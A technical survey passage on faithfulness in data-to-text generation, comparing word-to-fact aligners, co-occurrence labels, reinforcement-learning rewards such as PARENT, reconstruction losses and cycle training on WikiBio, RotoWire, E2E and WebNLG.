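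Each training example is one sentence with all the facts about its subject, which gives 796,446 examples. The aligner processes them as follows:

1. A recurrent network turns each property and its value into a vector $\mathbf{p}_i$, as in the generator's encoder.
2. Another recurrent network reads the sentence in both directions and produces a vector $\mathbf{w}_t$ for each word, which also reflects the surrounding words.
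3. The aligner calculates the dot product of each word with each fact and keeps the highest value for each word.
4. It adds up these values to get a score for the whole pair.

For a set of facts $\mathcal{P}$ and a sentence $s$, the score is

$$S_{\mathcal{P}s} = \sum_{t=1}^{|s|} \max_{i}\; \mathbf{p}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_t$$

Some facts may not be the best match for any word, even though every word has a best-matching fact. The table illustrates this with invented dot products for three words from the Flaherty text and two facts about him.

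| Word | Spouse entry | Death entry | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| married | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| writer | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Frances | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The score is 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.8. By itself this number means little, since the network could raise it just by making all its vectors longer. Training therefore compares it with the scores of mismatched pairs, which combine the same facts with another sentence $s'$, or the same sentence with another person's facts $\mathcal{P}'$. The true pair should score higher than both by at least 1. If its leads over them are

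$$d_1 = S_{\mathcal{P}s} - S_{\mathcal{P}s'} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_2 = S_{\mathcal{P}s} - S_{\mathcal{P}'s}$$

then the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; 1 - d_1) + \max(0,\; 1 - d_2)$$

Suppose the Flaherty facts score 0.6 with the wrong sentence and the Flaherty sentence scores 1.2 with the wrong facts. The first lead is then 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so the first term is 0. The second lead is only 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, so the second term is 0.4. Training can remove this loss by raising the true score, lowering the score with the wrong facts, or both.

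The formula above subtracts each lead from 1, whereas Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata add it, which gives $1 + d_1$ and $1 + d_2$. The conference proceedings version of their paper also adds it. In the example, the printed formula gives a loss of 2.2 + 1.6 = 3.8, and reducing that loss means making the true pair score *lower* than the mismatched ones. This contradicts their description, in which related facts and sentences should be more similar than unrelated ones.

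The reversal is almost certainly a misprint. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata cite Karpathy and Li (2014), *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, whose loss for matching words to regions of a picture is equivalent to the one above. Nie, Wang and Lin (2020), in *Learning Semantic Correspondences from Noisy Data-text Pairs by Local-to-Global Alignments*, also subtract the lead when they restate the 2018 loss. The aligner nearly always ranked the true pair above mismatched ones, whereas minimizing the printed loss would have put the true pair near the bottom.

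### From scores to both kinds of selection

After training, the aligner links a word to a fact if their dot product exceeds 0.22. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata set this threshold at the average similarity on their development data plus 0.75 standard deviations. In the example, the aligner links "married" and "Frances" to the spouse entry but leaves "writer", which scores 0.2, unaligned. It links no word to the death entry.

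The same links determine both data selection and text selection. Data selection keeps the facts linked to at least one word, so here it keeps the spouse but not the death. Text selection keeps the linked words, here "married" and "Frances" but not "writer".

A word can be unaligned without being unsupported. Words such as "is" and "a" express no fact, so a correct aligner can leave them unlinked even in a faithful sentence. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's example of ideal links for the Flaherty text leaves out "until" and "his". Yet the alignment labels they later use to train a generator divide all words into two groups, aligned and not aligned.

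The training loss can also encourage wrong links. The true score includes the best match of every word, so raising it in the example also strengthens the link between "writer" and the spouse entry. Mismatched pairs weaken that link whenever "writer" occurs with an unrelated spouse entry, so it should grow stronger if the word and the entry occur together more often in true pairs than in random ones. This probably makes little difference for an occasional detail such as "writer". But wedding years occur with spouse entries much more often than by chance, so the aligner could easily learn to treat them as supported. The additions that a generator is most likely to learn are therefore also the hardest for the aligner to detect.

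### How accurate the links are

Two annotators linked the words of 132 sentences to infobox entries. The aligner had an F-score of 0.36 against these links. The annotators' F-score against each other was 0.72, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1. The 0.36 may be slightly too high, because Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tuned the aligner on the same development data.

They also tried a baseline that wasn't trained on the pairs. It averaged standard word vectors for the words in each fact, and linked a word to a fact if the dot product of the word's vector and that average exceeded 0.4. Its F-score was only 0.057.

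To test whole pairs, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata mixed each correct pair with 14 wrong ones and ranked all 15 by score. The aligner gave the correct pair an average rank of 1.31, where 1 is perfect. The baseline averaged 7.99, and random ordering would average 8. Beating the baseline is therefore easy, because it learned nothing useful about which facts and sentences belong together.

Recognising the right pair is evidently much easier than finding the right links within it. This is a common result in multi-instance learning. Carbonneau and colleagues report that the method that classifies bags best is rarely the best at classifying the items in them, because a few clear items can determine the label of the whole bag. A name or an unusual profession is often enough to match a sentence to its infobox. The required lead of 1 is also small when spread over an average sentence of about 21 words,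 at about 0.05 per word. Once a few words provide that lead, the loss is zero and gives no signal for improving the other links.

Preprocessing made numbers easier to match. When a number in the text also occurred in a fact, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata replaced it with a placeholder naming the property and the position, such as the second part of the birth date. The aligner could therefore match many dates without learning much about them. Names and paraphrases don't get this help unless the word is too rare for the vocabulary.

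### Labels from co-occurrence and sentence structure

Rebuffel and colleagues produce labels without training a neural aligner. Their method scores each word between 0 and 1 for how well the table supports it, then gives all the words in a statement the same score.

The first step covers only nouns, names, adjectives and numbers. A word that occurs in a table entry scores 1 for that entry. For any other word $y$, the score depends on how many times the word and the entry $x$ occur together in the dataset, written $co_{y,x}$:

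$$\text{align}(y,x) = \left(\frac{co_{y,x}-m}{M-m}\right)^2$$

$M$ is the highest count any word has with this entry, and $m$ is 5. Counts of 5 or below score 0. The word's overall score is its highest score for any entry in the table.

In an invented example, the most frequent word for the entry "position: defender" occurs with it 1,005 times. If "footballer" occurs with it 805 times, the score is ((805 − 5)/(1,005 − 5))², or 0.64. If "english" occurs with it 405 times, the score is 0.16. Squaring favours words that nearly always accompany an entry over those that often do.

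The second step divides the sentence into statements using a dependency parser, a program that determines which words modify which others. Every word in a statement then gets the average score of that statement's nouns, names, adjectives and numbers. An adjective before a noun can form its own statement, so the method can mark "british" in "british track cyclist" as unsupported without also marking "track cyclist". Other rules score commas, conjunctions and brackets based on the words next to or inside them. Finally, a word counts as supported if its score is above 0.4.

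Averaging keeps the labels consistent within a phrase, but it can hide errors. If a statement has two scored words, one at 1 and the other at 0, the average is 0.5 and both count as supported. The method can also miss unsupported additions that are common. If "american" occurred 905 times with an entry such as "sport: baseball" whose highest count was 1,005, its score would be 0.81, and the method would accept the nationality even if the table did not list one.

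The final labels show whether any fact supports a word, but not which one. They therefore provide only text selection, whereas the 2018 aligner is also meant to provide data selection.

### Comparing the two on 300 sentences

Rebuffel and colleagues compared both sets of labels with human judgments on 300 WikiBio sentences, each from a different table. In the results below, precision and recall refer to the words marked as unsupported. The last row shows the calculated scores for marking words by coin toss.

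| Labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 aligner | 46.9% | 21.3% | 49.2% | 29.7% |
| Co-occurrence and sentence structure | 87.5% | 80.6% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 23% | 50% | 31% |

The published percentages imply that people marked about 23% of the words as unsupported, so a method that marked no words would be right 77% of the time. The co-occurrence labels reduced the error from 23% to 12.5%. The 2018 aligner did much worse than marking nothing, and slightly worse than a coin toss. It marked about 53% of words as unsupported, more than twice as many as people did.

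The improvement from co-occurrence labels is large, but the balance between false alarms and misses is less certain. In an appendix, Rebuffel and colleagues report different results for the same threshold, with a precision of 67.0% and a recall of 74.6%, and don't explain the difference. The F-score is similar at 70.6%, but a third of the marks are wrong instead of a fifth, and the method misses a quarter of the unsupported words instead of two fifths. The human labels also contain errors, since three expert annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on a pilot batch of 50 sentences.

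Rebuffel and colleagues also trained their generator, a network with three parallel decoders, with each set of labels. It scored 40.5 BLEU with their own labels and 32.2 with the 2018 labels.

### Whether 0.36 and 29.7% measure the same thing

Rebuffel and colleagues report 29.7% for the 2018 aligner, below the 36% that Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata had reported. They attribute the gap to the choice of sentences, because several of the original 132 could come from the same table. But the two scores appear to measure different abilities.

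The 0.36 measures how well the aligner links words to facts. To get credit for "Frances", the aligner has to link it to the spouse and not to one of the other entries, which number about 15 on average. Random links would seldom be right, so 0.36 is well above chance and shows that the aligner had learned something useful about links. The 29.7% measures how well the labels identify unsupported words, regardless of which fact supports the others. Chance performance on that task is about 31%, so the aligner had learned almost nothing about which words are unsupported.

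The retest may also have understated the 2018 aligner's accuracy because of words like "is" and "of". Rebuffel and colleagues print an example sentence about the banker Alex Wilmot-Sitwell, who runs Bank of America Merrill Lynch's operations in Europe and in "emerging markets excluding asia". The 2018 labels mark every word after "alex" as unsupported, including "of" and "and". Leaving such words unaligned is correct for an aligner, because there is no fact to link them to, but a test of unsupported words counts them as false alarms.

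This explains only part of the poor result, because the 2018 labels also mark the surname and the bank's full name, which are both in the infobox. The co-occurrence labels mark only "excluding asia", which is also a mistake. The infobox gives his region as "europe and emerging markets (ex-asia)", and the method does not recognise that "ex-asia" means the same thing.

### Why the 2018 labels are inconsistent

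Rebuffel and colleagues blame the random choice of mismatched pairs. If training contrasts a sentence about a swimmer with facts about a physicist, a few words about sport are enough for the network to tell them apart, so it doesn't need to learn that the swimmer's birth date is missing from the infobox. They suggest choosing the mismatched pairs more carefully but did not test this. A harder contrast might be another swimmer's infobox, or the correct infobox with one entry deleted.

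Results from Nie and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They retrained the 2018 aligner, with small changes, on two other datasets and had people label the words of the test texts. The aligner reached an F1 of 83.3% on E2E's restaurant descriptions, but only 45.6% on longer descriptions of computers. In E2E, a random mismatch always involves another restaurant with many of the same attributes, so the aligner must attend to individual values to tell the pairs apart. But E2E would be easier for almost any aligner, because it has only eight attributes, compared with 43 in the computer data, and far fewer of its pairs are noisy.

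Another likely cause is that the 2018 aligner decides on each word separately. Karpathy and Li warn that doing so scatters neighbouring words over different parts of a picture. They therefore add a bonus $\beta$ whenever two adjacent words have the same match. In the notation used above, with $a_t$ as the fact chosen for word $t$, the best set of links maximizes

$$\sum_{t} \mathbf{p}_{a_t}\cdot\mathbf{w}_t \;+\; \beta\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}[a_t = a_{t+1}]$$

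With $\beta = 0$, each word gets its best match, and a very large $\beta$ gives the whole sentence a single match. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata adopted the scoring but not the bonus. Rebuffel and colleagues average over statements, which has a similar effect to the bonus, and this effect may explain much of their method's advantage. However, smoothing can also match words to the wrong facts. In "married to writer Frances H. Flaherty", it would tend to attach "writer" to the spouse entry because the words on both sides belong there.

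### Words whose fact is missing from the source

Nie and colleagues address another limit of the 2018 aligner, which can link a word only to facts in the source paired with the text. If an E2E text contains "restaurant" but its source lists no type of venue, the aligner can at best leave the word unaligned. They add a network that labels the whole sequence of words and can choose any attribute in the dataset. It learns from words that match a value exactly, and uses the 2018 aligner's links as evidence for the rest. It can therefore label "restaurant" as a type of venue, and comparing this label with the source shows that the source lacks this fact.

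This method reached an F1 of 94.8% on E2E and 65.1% on the computer descriptions. The comparison with the 2018 aligner favours it somewhat, because the human labels include attributes missing from the source, which that aligner cannot predict. Nie and colleagues also used the method to refine E2E's training data. Of 630 test inputs, a generator trained on the original data made errors on 374, one trained on the refined data made errors on 84, and one trained on the version that Dušek and colleagues had cleaned with a handwritten script made errors on 62. Handwritten rules are still competitive for a small, fixed set of attributes, but nobody could write them for every property in Wikipedia.

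### Tables full of numbers

Rebuffel and colleagues warn that their co-occurrence method may not work on mostly numeric tables such as RotoWire's. If a report wrongly gives a player 12 points, the number 12 probably occurs somewhere in the box score, perhaps as another player's rebounds, so the word gets a score of 1. Co-occurrence counts don't help much either, because a pattern of "12" appearing in reports of games where someone scored 30 doesn't identify who scored 12.

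To check such a number, a method has to match it to the right player and type of statistic. The rules Wang used to purify RotoWire do this. Liang and colleagues' model also uses the type of record and field, but it still had trouble with American football reports, where the same names and numbers occur in several records. The accuracy of the co-occurrence labels on biographies is therefore poor evidence of how well they would work on match reports.

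## Training with selection signals in both directions

Links between words and facts help a generator only if its training uses them. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tried two ways to train with these links. One teaches the generator to predict which words the data supports while it learns to write. The other has the generator write its own texts and rewards it for using supported words. Later work kept the reward but calculated it with PARENT instead of an aligner. Other researchers added a network that turns the text back into data to check that the facts are still there.

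### Predicting a label for each word

In multi-task training, one network learns two tasks at once. Here the extra task is to predict alignment labels. Each word of a reference text gets a label $a_t$, which is 1 if the aligner linked the word to a fact and 0 if it did not. In the Flaherty text, "married" should have the label 1 and "writer" the label 0. The generator predicts the next word as usual, and an added output predicts the label of that word before the word is known:

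$$P(a_{t+1}=1 \mid y_{1:t}, X) = \sigma\big(\mathbf{v}_a\cdot\tanh(\mathbf{W}_c[\mathbf{c}_t;\mathbf{h}_t])\big)$$

As before, $\mathbf{c}_t$ is the attention-weighted mix of source vectors and $\mathbf{h}_t$ summarizes the text so far. The network learns $\mathbf{W}_c$ and $\mathbf{v}_a$, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Word prediction uses the same $\tanh$ layer, so training on the labels can also affect which words the network chooses.

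Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTL}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary likelihood loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}$ is the negative log probability of the correct labels. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for the first four epochs (passes through the training data) and to 0.9 for the other 16. The network therefore learns mainly where supported words belong during the first four epochs, and mainly how to write the text after that.

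As an invented example, suppose the network gives "writer" a probability of 0.01 and gives its correct label, 0, a probability of 0.8. The word loss is 4.6 and the label loss is 0.22. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, they contribute 0.46 and 0.20 to the total loss. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, the total is 4.17, nearly all of it from the word loss, and the quickest way to reduce it is to make "writer" more probable.

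Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata expected label prediction to smooth the probabilities of very common phrases such as "from 1914". But the word loss still trains the generator to produce every unsupported word in the reference. In the missing-nationality example, the probability of "american" that minimizes this loss is still 0.4, and a network with enough capacity can reach it while also predicting the labels well. The paper describes no step in which a predicted label of 0 stops the generator from writing a word, so any benefit must come through the shared layer.

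### Rewarding supported words

Reinforcement learning reduces the dependence on the reference text. The network tries out texts of its own and learns from a score:

1. The generator samples a text, drawing each word at random according to its predicted probabilities.
2. A program calculates the share of these words that are among the aligned words of the reference. This share, multiplied by a constant, is the reward $r$.
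3. Training makes the sampled words more probable if the reward was higher than expected, and less probable if it was lower.

In symbols, with $\hat{y}_t$ for the sampled words, the gradient of the loss is approximately

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} \approx -\sum_{t}\nabla\log P(\hat{y}_t\mid\hat{y}_{1:t-1},X)\,(r-b_t)$$

A small regression model predicts the expected reward $b_t$ from $\mathbf{h}_t$ alone. The paper omits the minus sign, presumably by mistake, because training without it would reduce the reward.

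In Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's example of ideal links, the aligned words about Flaherty's marriage are "married", "to", "Frances", "Flaherty", "death", "in" and "1951". If the aligner found exactly these, some made-up texts would score as follows:

| Generated text | Aligned words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flaherty married Frances | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Flaherty was married to Frances | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
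| Flaherty was married to writer Frances | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Flaherty from Michigan was married to Frances | 4 of 7 | 0.57 |

The reward discourages "writer", as intended, but it discourages "was" just as much. It also discourages "Michigan", which is in the infobox, because it is missing from the reference text. The reward favours short texts because it does not penalise leaving out a fact.

Another weakness is that the generator gets one reward for a whole stretch of text. In a 2021 paper, Rebuffel and colleagues object that this loses the main advantage of labeling each word. When the text with "writer" gets a low reward, "married" becomes less probable along with "writer". Training must sample many texts to isolate the word that caused the low reward.

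The reward also includes a direct penalty of 0.025 for each placeholder, such as YEAR, in the output, because these stand for years and numbers missing from the data.

A network that began by writing random words would hardly ever receive a reward, so Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata started from the trained plain generator and introduced reinforcement learning gradually. They cut the texts into blocks of 50 words. At first, the generator sampled only the last three words of each block, and ordinary likelihood training covered the other 47. Every two epochs, three more words moved from likelihood training to reinforcement learning. The generator sampled whole blocks only after 32 of the 35 epochs, so the unsupported words in the references continued to influence training almost to the end.

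### Results on Wikipedia biographies

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata used a version of WikiBio with the whole abstract of each article instead of just the first sentence. After removing one-sentence abstracts and people with fewer than six facts, they had 165,324 training pairs, with an average of 15 facts and 74 words each. For comparison, they wrote a template system that covers the 50 most frequent properties.

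Because the original abstracts contain so much unsupported content, the researchers had crowd workers revise 200 test-set abstracts. The workers deleted whatever the infobox did not support and edited the rest into well-formed text. Three workers revised each abstract, and their versions were very similar, with an average pairwise BLEU of 81.6.

Crowd workers also ranked five texts for each of the 200 infoboxes, with three rankings per infobox. The best possible mean rank is 1.

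| Text | BLEU, original abstracts | BLEU, revised abstracts | Ranked first | Ranked last | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 5.47 | 6.43 | 12.2% | 47.8% | 3.72 |
| Plain generator | 13.46 | 35.89 | 12.8% | 13.2% | 3.02 |
| Label prediction | 13.57 | 37.18 | 14.8% | 13.7% | 2.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.97 | 35.74 | 14.7% | 10.8% | 2.91 |
| Revised abstract | – | – | 47.0% | 9.2% | 2.27 |

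Compared with the plain generator, label prediction improved BLEU on the revised abstracts by 1.29 points and the mean rank by 0.12. The rank improvement was statistically significant, but the difference in rank between label prediction and reinforcement learning was not. The paper reports no significance test for reinforcement learning against the plain generator or for the BLEU scores. All three neural generators score far higher on the revised abstracts than on the originals, so that increase comes from the cleaner, shorter references, not from the new training.

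Reinforcement learning scored slightly below the plain generator on BLEU. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suggest that this may be because its texts were shorter. Shorter texts would be consistent with a reward based only on precision. When they compared only the first sentences with the original abstracts, reinforcement learning scored 38.1, close to label prediction (38.4) and above the plain generator (37.3).

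These gains are small, and it is unclear whether they reflect faithfulness at all, because nobody counted unsupported statements. The workers gave a single ranking for two criteria, whether a text was faithful to the table and whether it was comprehensible and fluent. Fluency seems to have weighed heavily, since the workers ranked the templates last almost half the time even though templates only insert values from the infobox. This was no doubt because of sentences like "The years of KM was 2013". An improvement of 0.12 in mean rank could therefore come from better wording alone. BLEU can't separate faithfulness from wording either, because a false nationality and a harmless change of wording can lower the score by the same amount.

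The outputs that Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata print for four people show that both schemes left plenty of errors. Each neural generator made at least one for every person:

| Person | Plain generator | Label prediction | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsey Burnette, singer | In a band "from YEAR to YEAR" | Called "Dorothy" | Called "Burnette Burnette" |
| Indrani Bose, physicist at the Bose Institute | Founder and CEO of something unnamed | Member of an institute of science and technology | Member of an institute of technology |
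| Aaron Moores, British swimmer | Called "Donald", from the United States | Called "Donald" | Called "Donald", from the United States |
| Kirill Moryganov, Russian footballer | Invented patronymic and a club not in the data | Called English | Invented patronymic |

Label prediction was the only method that got Moryganov's nationality wrong. Reinforcement learning left out Burnette's band. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata consider omission better than inventing details in some cases, though readers may prefer the fuller text in others. The repeated surname in "Burnette Burnette" may be a side effect of the reward. If a repeated word counts each time, writing the surname twice gets the same reward as writing the full name.

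Both schemes also depended on the 2018 aligner, whose labels were no better than chance at identifying unsupported words in the later test on 300 sentences. If the aligner wrongly links "american" to a fact, the reward encourages the generator to write it. The weak results may therefore be due more to bad labels than to a bad way of using them, but the experiments can't distinguish the two causes. A revision that Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata posted in 2019 doesn't resolve this, because it keeps the conference version's formulas, scores and sample outputs and adds only a footnote about PARENT.

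### PARENT as the reward

PARENT needs no aligner and compares a text with both the table and the reference, so it is a natural candidate for a reward. In *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020) used it to further train two generators already trained on the references. One was a recurrent network and the other a transformer, and both could copy words from the table.

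For each table, the generator produces two texts. It samples $Y^c$ at random from its predicted probabilities, and it builds $Y^b$ by taking the most probable word every time. The reward is the difference between their scores:

$$r = \text{PARENT}(Y^c)-\text{PARENT}(Y^b)$$

If the sampled text scores 0.60 and the other 0.55, the reward is 0.05, and training makes the words of the sampled text more probable. If the sampled text scores only 0.50, training makes its words less probable. Subtracting the other text's score allows for the difficulty of the example. A badly divergent reference lowers both scores, so it doesn't by itself count against the sampled text.

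The total loss combines the reward with ordinary likelihood training on the reference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -r\sum_t \log P(y^c_t\mid y^c_{1:t-1},X)$$

The likelihood term is meant to keep the text fluent. Rebuffel and colleagues first tried $\gamma = 0.9987$, a value from earlier work on summarization. The generator learned to raise its PARENT score considerably without writing better text. Its output became much less fluent, and its BLEU score was less than half that of previous models.

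They settled on $\gamma = 0.9$. At this value, the reference, with its unsupported words, can still influence the loss more than the sampled text does, because the rewards are small. A reward of 0.05 gives the sampled text a weight of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, while the reference has a weight of 0.1. At $\gamma = 0.9987$, the weights would be about 0.05 and 0.0013, which may explain why fluency collapsed.

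Rebuffel and colleagues also left table coverage out of the reward because it was slow to compute and would have encouraged the generator to mention everything in the input table. They did use it to score the finished generators. The results table gives the scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Dataset and generator | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio, recurrent | 78.70 → 80.01 | 45.16 → 46.60 | 42.80 → 44.17 |
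| WikiBio, transformer | 80.02 → 80.37 | 44.31 → 45.83 | 41.09 → 42.40 |
| WebNLG, recurrent | 73.15 → 74.51 | 69.91 → 70.68 | 54.90 → 63.20 |
| WebNLG, transformer | 75.17 → 75.06 | 64.15 → 66.70 | 53.45 → 57.07 |

Recall rose significantly in all four cases. Precision, the part of PARENT that falls when a text adds unsupported words, rose significantly only for the recurrent network on WikiBio, by 1.3 points. Some improvement was to be expected because the generators had trained on nearly the same score. Shorter texts don't explain the recurrent network's gain in precision, since its WikiBio texts grew slightly, from 19.2 to 19.8 words on average. It also copied more words from the tables.

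For 100 WikiBio tables, people then compared the recurrent network's output after reinforcement learning with the reference texts and with an earlier system's output. The earlier system's attention mechanism has to cover every table entry, and its reward combines BLEU with a word-frequency score.

| Text | Fluent or mostly fluent | Factual | Table rows expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia reference | 91.7% | 32.1% | 4.25 |
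| Earlier system | 84.5% | 58.3% | 4.45 |
| PARENT reward | 94.0% | 72.6% | 4.22 |

The lead of 14 percentage points over the earlier system is large and came with only a small loss of coverage. But the annotators did not judge the same network before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. That network's PARENT precision was 78.7, compared with 76.1 for the earlier system, which suggests that it was already more faithful. Even with the reward, more than a quarter of the texts did not count as factual.

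Like PARENT, the reward credits unsupported words that are also in the reference. Adding an unsupported "american" raises the reward if the reference contains the word and lowers it otherwise. Reinforcement learning should therefore discourage additions that few references contain, but may encourage those that most references contain.

Rebuffel and colleagues also warn against using PARENT on tables that cover several people or teams. In RotoWire, "James Harden scored 20 points" could get a high PARENT score if any player in the game had scored 20.

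Rewards for large language models can fail in much the same way. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) describes training models to answer questions from a given text. Models rewarded only for correct short answers tended to copy pieces of the text and lost the ability to write long answers. To fix this, the training method has the model write a long and a short answer to each question and rewards them separately. *RSAT* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to small language models that reason about tables. Ordinary fine-tuning first teaches them the output format, and a reward with several components then teaches them to base their answers on evidence in the table.

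### Reading the text back into data

Reconstruction approaches the problem from the other side. If a text expresses the right facts, a second network should be able to recover those facts from it. Wiseman and colleagues added such a test to the training loss for RotoWire's basketball reports in 2017. Their second network does not read the words themselves. It reads the decoder's vectors $\mathbf{h}_t$, which Wiseman and colleagues divide into blocks of consecutive positions. For each block $\mathbf{b}_i$, it makes $K$ guesses at a record, each consisting of a player or team, a value and a type such as points. The loss for the block is

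$$\mathcal{L}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\min_{r\in s}\big[-\log p_k(r\mid\mathbf{b}_i)\big]$$

where $s$ is the box score and $p_k(r\mid\mathbf{b}_i)$ is the probability that guess $k$ gives to record $r$. The minimum picks the record that the guess already considers most probable. If a guess gives a probability of 0.3 to Dwight Howard's 17 rebounds and less to every other record, the loss for that guess is 1.2, and training strengthens the link to the rebounds. (The published formula has the minus sign outside the minimum, which would pick the least probable record and contradicts the description in the paper.) The second network is needed only for training.

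Wiseman and colleagues added this loss to their joint copy model, in which copied values and ordinary words compete in one distribution. In another version, they also penalized differences between the $K$ guesses. The table below shows the share of extracted records that match the box score on development data, along with crowd workers' counts of supported and contradicted facts per sentence. The models generated all their texts by picking the most probable word at each step.

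| Text | Correct records | Supported facts | Contradicted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint copy | 47.6% | 1.65 | 2.31 |
| Joint copy with reconstruction | 57.8% | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| Joint copy with reconstruction and penalty | 60.7% | 2.43 | 1.16 |
| Conditional copy | 68.9% | 3.05 | 1.48 |
| Journalists' reports | 91.8% | 2.04 | 0.70 |

With beam search, reconstruction alone raised the share of correct records from 47.0% to 62.1%. It also helped by human counts, in which the version with the penalty had significantly more supported facts and significantly fewer contradicted ones than plain joint copying.

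The conditional copy model had more correct records without any reconstruction loss. Its training indicates which records could have produced each copied word, and Wiseman and colleagues point out that this amounts to reconstruction at the level of single words. The model's better result is therefore not evidence against reconstruction, but it suggests that direct information about individual words works better than guesses about a whole block.

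Reconstruction is better suited to preventing contradictions and omissions than additions. It tests whether the source facts can be recovered from the text, but not whether the source supports everything in the text. A report that gives every statistic correctly and then invents a knee injury can have as low a reconstruction loss as one that stops after the statistics.

#### The objection from content selection

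Rebuffel and colleagues raise a more basic objection in both of their papers. In the 2021 paper, they argue that a reconstruction loss assumes a one-to-one match between source and text, while a generator that selects content is supposed to leave facts out. A short biography of Flaherty need not mention that he died of cerebral thrombosis, but then nobody could recover the cause of death from the text. The conflict would be extreme for RotoWire, because a typical report expresses about 27 of several hundred records. To make every record recoverable, a generator would have to list the whole box score.

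The objection is strong against a loss that covers the entire source, but Wiseman and colleagues' loss covers only the $K$ records per block that are easiest to recover, so leaving out a record adds no penalty. Noisy references cause a different problem. A block about a team's next opponent may express no record, yet the loss still requires $K$ of them, much as attention has to spread its weights over the table even when no entry fits.

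Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning*, avoid the objection by reconstructing only the records that the text should express. For training, they extract these $k$ records from the reference report by matching its names and numbers to the box score. Each record has four fields: the type, the player or team, the value, and whether it belongs to the home or visiting side. Another recurrent network reads the decoder's vectors and has to reproduce every field in order, with the loss

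$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\frac{1}{4k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\log p(r_{z_i,j})$$

where $r_{z_i,j}$ is field $j$ of the $i$th selected record. Records outside the selection do not appear in the formula. Chen and colleagues add a term meant to stop the network from concentrating on the most frequent fields, and they report that reconstruction made the generated statements considerably more precise. Its success depends on the selection, however. If the extraction misses a record that the report expresses, the loss no longer protects that record.

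Wang combined another form of table reconstruction with the purified RotoWire reports and a generator that selects records before writing. In the generator's output, 95.7% of the extracted facts were correct. The purification and the selection step also contributed to that figure, so it does not measure the effect of reconstruction alone. In 2021, Rebuffel and colleagues still described reconstruction losses as only marginally effective on noisy datasets and hard to tune without expert knowledge.

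### Cycle training

Cycle training uses reconstruction as a complete method for training two networks, one that writes text from data and one that extracts data from text. It needs few matched pairs, or none, because each network produces training inputs for the other. *CycleGT* (2020) trained such a system without any pairs and achieved results comparable to many supervised models. However, it relied on an existing program to find the names in a text and would fail on names the program did not recognise.

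Wang, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training*, removed this dependence by using the pretrained network T5 for both directions. The data are triples, written out as a string with tags for subject, predicate and object. Training alternates between two cycles:

1. **Data to text to data.** The writing network, which stays fixed, turns data $d$ into a text $\hat{t}$. The extracting network then learns to recover $d$ from $\hat{t}$.
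2. **Text to data to text.** The extracting network, now fixed, turns a human-written text $t$ into data $\hat{d}$. The writing network then learns to reproduce $t$ from $\hat{d}$.

The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{d} = -\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_i\log p(d_i\mid d_{<i},\hat{t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{t} = -\frac{1}{|t|}\sum_i\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i},\hat{d})$$

where $d_{<i}$ and $t_{<i}$ are the parts of the data string and the text before position $i$. Each loss trains only the network that does the recovering. The error cannot pass back through the intermediate text or data, because these consist of separate words and not of continuous numbers.

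The text-to-data-to-text cycle could reduce additions because it builds the source from the text. Dušek and colleagues achieved something similar for E2E by changing the attributes to fit the texts. For example, if a sentence says Flaherty was married "from 1914" and the extracting network produces one triple for the spouse and another for the year, the writing network learns to give a wedding year when the data contain one. But if the extracting network misses the year, the writing network again has to produce "1914" from data that lack it.

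The data-to-text-to-data cycle has a similar weakness. If the writing network omits a fact, the extracting network is still trained to recover it, so it may learn to guess facts that aren't in the text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the intermediate outputs are correct, an assumption that can mislead training, especially early on.

They tested cycle training on WebNLG, E2E and two collections of descriptions of Wikipedia tables. The networks started with ordinary training on 100 matched pairs and then used the rest of the texts and data without the pairing. Two experts counted errors in 204 outputs. The results are errors per 100 source triples, averaged over the datasets:

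| Training | Contradictions | Unsupported additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs, ordinary training | 8.1 | 14.8 | 21.4 |
| 100 pairs, then cycle training | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| All pairs, ordinary training | 2.1 | 11.5 | 8.5 |

Cycle training led to far fewer errors of all three kinds than ordinary training on the same 100 pairs. For example, one source gives the photographer Liselotte Grschebina's birthplace as Karlsruhe, Germany, and her nationality as Israeli. After ordinary training, the network wrote that she was born in "Karlsruhe, Israel". After cycle training, it put Karlsruhe in Germany but left out her nationality.

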